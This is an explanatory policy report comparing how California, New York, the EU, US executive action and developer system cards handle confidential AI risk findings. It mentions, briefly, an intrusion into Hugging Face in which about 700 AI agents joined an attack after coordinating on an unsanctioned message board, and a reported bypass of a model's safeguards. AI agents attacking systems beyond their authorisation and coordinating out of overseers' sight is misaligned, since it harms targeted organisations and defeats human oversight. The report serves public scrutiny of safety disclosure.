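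The most prominent incident of 2026 was the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. A developer that only discovers a dangerous capability in testing is even further from meeting the threshold.

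Few people can check what the state receives. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not the internal-use summaries. The office or the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual account of incidents with anonymised, combined details. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the office may struggle to say anything informative without revealing which company was involved.

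Employees could expose a misleading summary, but SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrow. They cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They don't cover talking to journalists, as Mills's unnamed sources did. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An older California law still protects other employees who report violations.

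*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new California laws on outside AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. One creates a voluntary scheme for approved auditors, and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations in November for broader incident reporting and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, but these are still proposals.

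### What New York changed

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version copies most of California's SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical in the two states. A small difference in wording might matter in court. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it.

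The more important changes concern confidential reporting. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that period can start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. But the definition of an incident is the same as California's, so even with the shorter deadline, developers would not have had to report the Hugging Face case.

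A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule. The office may share those summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. More officials in New York can therefore learn about a worrying assessment than SB 53 expressly provides for in California. But the incident reports and summaries are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, so the public can't request them.

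The two states would also respond differently if Washington created its own reporting system. Both allow their offices to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict. In New York, a developer using this option must send the state a copy of each report. California's law has no such requirement, so its officials might lose sight of incidents that they would otherwise have heard about. (Executive Order 14409, the federal order of June 2026, deals with classified testing and voluntary review before release.)

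New York's office can make further rules, including new requirements to report or publish information, so it could ask about dangerous capabilities directly without waiting for the legislature. Its first annual report isn't due until January 2028, but the report may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

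### The European Union

The European Union gives its regulator more information than either state does, but it guarantees less information to the public. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this threshold is lower than California's; it is a tenth as high, so it covers more models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and the Commission keeps a public list of such models.

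The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Those who don't sign have to show it another way.

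Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and an unredacted report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The public is entitled only to summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers may remove anything from these summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. In California, by contrast, state officials initially see the same redacted document about a newly released model as the public does.

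The Code's deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. Signatories have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which count even if nobody is hurt. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face seems to fit these rules much better than it fits SB 53.

The EU relies on its general law on access to documents and the AI Act's confidentiality rules rather than exempting model reports outright. Anyone may ask the Commission for a document. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, and it can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request for a model report would probably fail, but the requester could challenge the refusal in court.

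| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Public gets | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments with each release | Same | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
| Only officials get | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Same | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
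| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Same | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Public-records requests | Confidential reports exempt | Confidential reports exempt | Possible, with exceptions for security and commerce |
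| Who can check the confidential part | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and experts it appoints |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. On paper, these powers make it the strongest checker of the three. But European citizens have to trust it more, since they may see little of what it has read.

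### What developers promise voluntarily

Before any of these laws applied, developers had promised to share some findings with governments. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, they agreed to be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Even then, they were to share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

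Google DeepMind's promise leaves the company similar freedom. If a model reached one of the critical capability levels in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google would "aim" to share information with appropriate government authorities where this would help to make AI safer. So Google first decides whether the risk is unmitigated, then whether telling a government would be useful. A government that heard nothing could not tell whether Google had found no such capability, had found one and considered its safeguards sufficient, or had decided against telling anyone.

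Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since rewritten, made a firmer promise. It committed Anthropic to notify a relevant US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard level at the time. Anthropic had to decide whether a model needed them anyway, so if it announced stronger protections, outsiders could ask whether it had sent the notice.

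Stelling and colleagues, from the research group SaferAI, assessed the published frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A developer that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unreasonable standard can't explain all of the low scores.

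Stelling and colleagues' main complaint about wording, which applies to Google's promise and many others, is that most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions such as pausing development. Developers also often did not make clear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues grant that this may be pragmatic when the science is so uncertain, but conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to letting outsiders hold them to account. The scores measure what companies have written, so a company with a vague framework could still behave well in practice.

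Vague promises are a bigger problem now that California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A promise to "consider" telling a government is hard to break, so the developers that commit to the least also face the least legal risk. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation, and OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed this two months later.

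### A finding that nobody outside expects

Suppose a developer finds that a new model could guide a small team through making a dangerous pathogen. If it releases the model in California with safeguards, it must publish a summary of the risk assessment and its result. It can redact the details, but readers will normally learn that it tested for this and roughly what it found. Because they know that details are being withheld, critics can ask for more.

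If the developer keeps the model for its own researchers, it hasn't deployed anything, so it owes the public no report. It must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use". But the danger is mainly what outsiders could do if they obtained the model, and the developer could argue that this isn't a risk from internal use. If that reading is right, the developer can leave the finding out of even the confidential summary. New York's law uses the same phrase, so the finding could then be a deep secret from the state governments as well as from the public.

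Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company might therefore break the law if it assured people that its models could not help with such weapons. Never mentioning the unreleased model would be less legally risky.

The European rules might not cover the finding either, since their main duties start when a developer puts a model on the EU market, and it is less clear how far they apply to a model used only by the developer's own staff. If the developer releases the model there, the AI Office gets the full report. The public may then know that a report exists but not what it contains. That is closer to a shallow secret, although few people could guess that this report was alarming.

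Routine filing has a security advantage. If developers contacted the state only when they had found something dangerous, a rival who learned of the contact could draw the kind of conclusion Flyorov drew from the missing physics papers. When developers file a summary every three months, the filing itself doesn't show that they have found anything. But the regular schedule also means that a legislator who knows the summaries exist can't tell when to ask about one. California's annual report won't help the legislator, because it covers incidents. It could accurately record none in a year when every large developer had found that one of its models could help make a pathogen.

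## Confidential testing in the United States since June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created classified tests of how well AI models can hack computer systems and a voluntary, confidential review of the strongest models before release. The White House has also withheld the rules of that review. California and New York keep some reports secret too, but the laws that define those reports are public.

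### How the order works

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up both parts. The NSA breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, and CISA helps defend civilian networks.

The classified part is a "benchmarking process" that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director makes the determination in consultation with other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not provide for telling the public the threshold or the results.

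A developer in the voluntary framework can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, so a developer might give the government a model on 1 March, give it to a few banks and software companies on 31 March, and release it to the public in May or never. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

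The order adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models, so, formally, a developer can decline to take part. A briefing from the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), still advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

Developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public. The American test is arguably a better measure of danger than the EU's computing threshold, because it is based on what a model can do, and a fairly small model can be good at hacking. But because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats every developer the same way.

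The test also covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a small team through making a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model, so the order gives its developer no reason to tell the government about it.

### The case for classifying the tests

The best argument for secrecy is that the tests themselves could help attackers. A realistic hacking test needs a target, at least one flaw in that target, and a way to tell whether the attack worked. If the NSA writes such tests, some will plausibly use flaws or techniques that the agency knows and most attackers don't, and anyone who obtained the tests would learn them too. Detailed results would also show attackers which parts of an attack to give a model.

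Publication could also spoil the tests. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model trained on the answers to a test may score well on it without being able to do similar tasks outside the test. The agencies would then need new tests for each generation of models.

The argument is weaker for the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold could avoid the review by tuning a model to score just below it, but if the review is really voluntary, the developer can already decline it.

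The argument that disclosure warns attackers is weaker still for overall scores. A reader of the UK AI Security Institute's 73% success rate for Mythos Preview learns roughly how strong the model is, but not how to carry out any of the hacking tasks. The figure might attract some attackers' attention, though Anthropic's announcement had already attracted far more.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, in a comment IAPP quotes from the New York Times. In it, she defends testing models with industry's help, which few of the critics oppose, but doesn't explain how much of the process has to be secret.

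### The halt to CAISI's publications

Until June the public had another source of government test results in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models and had published some of its findings. On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the unit. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent agency, the standards institute NIST, only a consulting role.

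CAISI had reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but it isn't clear how many were public. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican who objected to the halt, cites two, from September 2025 and May 2026, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Budd, 2026). If most of the published evaluations were of Chinese models, the halt deprived the public of less information about American developers than the figure of 40 suggests.

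On 26 June, Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and did not ask for the classified tests to be released. He argued that other researchers benefit from CAISI's published work, and wrote that CAISI had published security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models so that businesses and others could avoid unsafe products.

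Budd's example shows that the word "evaluation" covers findings with very different risks. If CAISI publishes a weakness in a DeepSeek model, attackers may exploit it, but a business can protect itself the same day by choosing another model. Switching doesn't help if CAISI publishes that an American model is good at writing exploits, since attackers can use that model whatever the business uses. A blanket halt withholds both kinds of finding, although the case for secrecy is much weaker for the first.

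Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text is ambiguous, because the phrase "such a determination", which describes what the director decides, could refer only to the threshold for a covered model. If Budd's reading is right, an intelligence agency decides what independent researchers learn about AI models' hacking skills, and intelligence agencies have good reasons to be cautious about sharing.

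### The framework nobody outside could read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the agencies had met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The official conceded that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

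The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only participating companies would get the details, and officials met with invited companies that day to explain the framework.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering only models whose developers don't release their code to the public. Open-weight models therefore seem to fall outside it, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at exploitation in August.

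Other basic facts were still missing in the autumn. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of them, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could also limit what the public learns, because the UK's AI Security Institute has published some of the most useful independent results on American models and can't test an unreleased model that the developer isn't allowed to share.

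### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request federal records. None had produced any records by 1 September, when it sued all four.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", which covers the framework's text, the names and terms of the participants, and the criteria for giving organisations access to models. It excludes the classified benchmark and the thresholds. Protect Democracy also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July under the same order to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The White House had not named the companies in GOLD EAGLE or the law that authorised it.

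The White House science office soon released 132 pages, which astonished the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. But Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. Readers could learn little more than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the discussion.

On 15 September the group agreed to narrow its request to four categories of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it had made that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal by letter on 30 October, on behalf of all four agencies.

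The letter came with an index describing each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and were withholding every page. They also said they could not release any part of a record separately.

- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.
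- A draft of the executive order from 24 May, also seven pages, is the only record that the government identified as covering the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one letter telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a model early.

The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", the ground for FOIA's Exemption 1. It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of commercial information, and the protection of presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

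The national security claim for the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's August statement that it was unclassified, because Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information. The official may have been wrong, somebody may have classified the document later, or it may contain a few classified lines. In the last case, one would expect the government to black out those lines and release the rest.

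The earliest emails in the index about trusted partners date from 25 June, more than a month before the framework, so officials were approving organisations before they had finished writing the procedure. The government said it chooses the partners from confidential customer lists that it receives for national security purposes, which seems to favour existing customers of the large developers. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, which could mean that companies joined without written terms or that the search missed them.

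Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November. Neither a ruling nor the framework appears to have become public by early December.

### Who objects, and why

Smaller developers have the most practical complaint. The Next Web reports that officials previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A large developer that attended the meetings can plan its release dates around what it learned, but a startup that was left out can't find out how the government decides whether its next model is covered or what officials would do with a copy of the model.

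The choice of trusted partners affects far more companies than the review does. A security firm with early access to a strong hacking model can look for flaws in its customers' systems before its competitors can. A firm that officials turned down or never considered has no published criteria to appeal to, and may not know that a rival has the model.

Two entrepreneurs supported the lawsuit with sworn statements. Tom Chavez is a partner in a studio that founds and invests in AI companies (*Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026), and Arthur E. Rothrock heads a company that makes AI software for lawyers (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026). Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that investors and businesses are making irreversible commitments under rules they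 cannot see.

Legislators have a similar problem. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) is by a California state senator who represents part of Silicon Valley. According to the memorandum, California's legislature faced votes on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, so its members couldn't tell whether a state rule would duplicate or contradict it.

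A 2015 law gave legal protections to companies that share information about cyber threats, but these were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had said that without them GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress had to decide whether to extend protections for a programme whose terms, according to Protect Democracy, it had never seen. The government later cited the same law as a reason to withhold the records.

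Civil-society groups from the left and right also wrote to Trump on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, thanked the administration for its work on AI security and urged it to publish the framework. Rocco reports 28 signatories in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*. In a related complaint, the Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public should not have to accept AI's results on faith in institutions.

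Protect Democracy also suspects that officials might favour some companies or countries for improper reasons. It offers no evidence that they have done so in choosing trusted partners. While the names and criteria remain secret, it would be hard for the group to find such evidence or for the government to clear itself.

### What an attacker could use

Some of the withheld material would help someone plan an attack much more than the rest. The judgements in this table are rough because the documents are secret.

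| Withheld item | Help to an attacker | What outsiders could judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and detailed results | Probably substantial | Whether the tests are realistic |
| Threshold for a covered model | Small | Whether the NSA treats developers alike |
| CAISI's overall scores | Small | Whether developers' own claims are accurate |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate | Whether officials play favourites |
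| Criteria for choosing partners | Very small | Whether the process is fair |
| Text of the framework | Very small for most of it | What developers agree to, and what the government may do with a model |
| Legal basis | None | Whether officials have exceeded their powers |

The partners' names are the hardest case. Attackers could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to choose where to steal that access. The hobbyists who got into Mythos Preview in April used a contractor's login. But Anthropic itself had named its eleven outside launch partners. It did not name all of the more than 40 other organisations, some of which may be easier to break into than Apple or Google. The government could do something similar, or publish the number of partners in each industry.

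Some of the framework could also be sensitive. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats that apply while the government has access to a model. If the seven pages describe where officials keep a model and who can log in, they would be useful to a spy. A spy is much less likely to benefit from learning how a developer applies for a review, how long officials have to reply, or whether a company can contest the result.

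The legal basis is the easiest item to judge. Officials could name the statute they rely on without releasing the draft order. Attackers would gain nothing from this, and a company that objected to the review would know what to challenge in court. Governments have a reasonable interest in protecting candid advice from their lawyers, and a draft order that contains legal discussion may well qualify.

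The government has a strong case for withholding the part that the order openly classified, but Protect Democracy never asked for that part. The government's case for withholding the procedure looks weak. It might be stronger if the seven pages are full of technical detail, which a judge could check in private.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after the order, officials acted on a private warning about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released earlier that month as the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also develops its own models, had reportedly told officials about a way around the model's safeguards.

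On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive covering both models. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended access worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic may have cut off everyone because it could hardly work out in 90 minutes which of its users were foreign nationals.

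Officials treated the problem as an urgent threat to national security. Anthropic disputed its severity and complained that the directive gave no specific details of the concern. Access to Mythos 5 returned first, for organisations the government had designated as trusted partners. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the bureau lifted the controls on both models.

Each side had reasons to see the matter as it did. Anthropic was losing revenue and reputation every day, so it would have preferred to call the problem minor. Officials would have taken most of the blame if an attacker had used the model while they hesitated, whereas most of the harm from acting too soon would fall on others. Amazon's incentives are less clear. It would lose money if Anthropic did badly, which makes a malicious report less likely, but it also competes with Anthropic to some extent.

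The suspension may also have been retaliation. In an account of the lawsuit, Allen notes that the administration had previously retaliated against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology, and links to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Retaliation would be a serious abuse, but OpenAI also faced restrictions that month, which suggests a more general worry about strong models. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, calling the government's actions an overreaction to predictable concerns. Khan blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approval.

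The public had no good way to choose between these accounts. To judge how severe the problem was, outsiders would have needed to know what harmful tasks the model could do once someone bypassed its safeguards, how much skill the bypass took, and whether the same approach worked on rival models that remained available. If it did, suspending one model would have protected nobody for long. Outsiders would also have needed to know whether government experts had reproduced Amazon's finding before the bureau acted on it.

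Officials may have lifted the controls because Anthropic repaired its safeguards within 18 days, in which case the suspension allowed time for a useful fix. Or they may have concluded that they had overestimated the danger. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the two suggest opposite lessons about what to do next time.

The bureau could have given the public useful information without describing the bypass: what kind of harm it feared, whether its own experts had confirmed the report, and whether the developer had since fixed the fault. Attackers already knew from the suspension that Fable 5 had some weakness that alarmed the government, so they would have learned little more from these details.

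#### What the private warning achieved

Amazon's private report worked in one respect: it reached people who could act, and they acted quickly, without the government publicly describing the method. A public post by Amazon would have been much riskier, because anyone with an account could have tried the method before Anthropic could block it.

But the people who received the warning could only switch the model off, whereas Anthropic could repair it. If Anthropic's account is right, the directive required it to stop but left out what needed fixing, which an ordinary report of a software flaw would have included. Anthropic may have learned more from Amazon or from later talks with officials, but any delay in passing on the details would have prolonged the suspension unnecessarily.

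The warning also effectively became public. Customers around the world lost the model on the same day, so everyone who followed the news learned that the government considered it dangerous. This was about the worst combination for disclosure, because attackers learned that the model was worth trying to bypass, while citizens got almost none of the facts needed to judge whether officials had handled it well.

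The legal basis was uncertain too. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that these rules are poorly suited to chatbots. A foreign user with an account has only potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and the bureau had said that potential access is not a release. The government could instead have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created a category for model weights.

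Rothrock's company, Legion LegalTech, sued the United States over the controls on 23 June. The government lifted them a week later, which probably removed the most urgent reason for a court to examine them. The precedent that officials can suspend a model in 90 minutes may therefore stand without a judge having looked at the evidence.

#### GPT-5.6 and a quieter restriction

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still under controls, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the "long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to widen access.

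Critics with quite different politics concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", citing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, made much the same claim after the framework was finished. The order disclaims any power to require a licence, but a developer that has watched a competitor lose its newest model in 90 minutes has a strong reason to agree to officials' requests.

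Outsiders had even less to examine in OpenAI's case, because there was no public order. Users notice when a government withdraws a model, but a delay at the government's request is harder to notice because most people have not yet used the model. Most would not have known about the request to OpenAI if the news had not leaked.

One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the Hugging Face intrusion that OpenAI disclosed in July. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy contrasts these publications with the government's silence.

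The contrast is a little unfair, since OpenAI was explaining an attack that had already happened, while the NSA wants to keep using its tests. But other developers can use the two reports to check their own models for the same behaviour. Officials had been deciding who could use GPT-5.6 only weeks before the disclosure, and nobody outside the process can tell whether they had tested for similar behaviour.

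## How system cards choose between detail and vagueness

Because the government's tests are classified, people outside the companies have to rely mainly on what developers publish about their models. In 2019, OpenAI had to decide how much to publish about a model that was dangerous mainly because it could write plausible text.

### GPT-2 and hints of danger

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a sentence or two into several paragraphs of believable prose. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the full dataset, mainly because it feared that people would use them to produce disinformation cheaply. It had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed.

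The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. It objected that OpenAI had described the danger in a bullet-point list of general risks, without a rigorous assessment behind them. Independent researchers could not study the risks or look for remedies without the model, while powerful organisations could build their own. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics full access and to consult outside experts before making another decision like this.

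EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure in computer security. It argued that no software maker could patch society against fake news, and that waiting would not make the model safer to release. OpenAI had also given no release date. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The secrecy was shorter than EFF had feared, but its complaint about evidence still stands, because readers in February had almost no evidence for judging whether the warning was proportionate.

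### Late cards and missing cards

By 2025 the leading developers were publishing detailed test results as well as their concerns. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published that May, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The card includes the task, the comparison group and the result but omits the plans. Anthropic also published a separate report on the safeguards it was adding.

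xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all and published one about six weeks later. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but until August the public had only that assurance. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. Marks worked for a competitor, though one that had published its own results. California's SB 53 now requires a report at release from the large developers it covers.

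A developer can also publish a card that leaves out the strongest version of a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computing power on each answer. A reader could easily have taken the card's scores as the limit of what GPT-5.4 could do.

Anthropic's recent system cards each cover two configurations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Readers therefore need to know which configuration produced a score. In June, two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

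### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra side by side

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is useful to compare with Anthropic's April documents on Mythos Preview. Both developers believed their model had exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic withheld its model from the public, whereas OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. The cyber column for Mythos Preview covers both the card and Anthropic's technical post.

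| | Mythos Preview: biology | Mythos Preview: cyber | GPT-6 Astra: biology | GPT-6 Astra: cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | CB-1 uncertain; CB-2 not reached | None behind the decision to withhold | "High" as a precaution; "Critical" not reached | "Critical" reached |
| Tasks named | Constructing a catastrophic scenario | Finding and exploiting flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg, Firefox and others | Laboratory troubleshooting; harmless stand-ins for pathogen design | Exploiting known and unknown flaws, including in an unnamed browser and operating system |
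| Example of a score | All the graduates' plans had critical shortcomings | 181 working Firefox exploits, against 2 for Opus 4.6 | 55.8% on virology troubleshooting | 86 of 226 challenges set by an outside tester |
| Human comparison | Experts, who produced largely feasible plans | Expert time needed for some tasks | Scores of human experts on the same questions | Mostly the previous model instead |
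| Elicitation | Trial with biology PhD graduates | Ordinary coding tool and a one-paragraph prompt | Adjustment for refusals; a version trained not to refuse | Ordinary coding tool, up to 64 helper agents, no expert hints |
| Safeguards | Those for CB-1, applied anyway | Vetted partners; monitoring without automatic blocking | Refusals, filters, bans, vetted access | The same, plus monitoring for unauthorised acts by the model |
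| Left out | The plans themselves | Details of unpatched flaws; overall false-alarm rate | Detailed threat scenarios; how far experts disagreed on thresholds | Product names; exploit methods; success rate of the expert-led tests |

Both developers have published newer cards. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This change is useful because it makes it harder for a developer to decide after a bad result that the test didn't count toward the threshold. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI again rated its models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology.

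Anthropic organises its cards differently. The newest one puts biological threats under the evaluations for the Responsible Scaling Policy and gives cyber its own chapter. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, follows the same numbering (Mowshowitz, 2026). This arrangement may help explain why Anthropic could publish so many hacking results for Mythos Preview in April without tying its decision to a threshold.

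### What OpenAI disclosed about biology

OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra had reached the High level, at which a model could help a novice produce a known biological threat. For each test, it gave the number of questions and the score it treated as a warning sign. On most tests, the warning score was that of an expert at about the 80th percentile.

| Test | Questions | Experts | Warning score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
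|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

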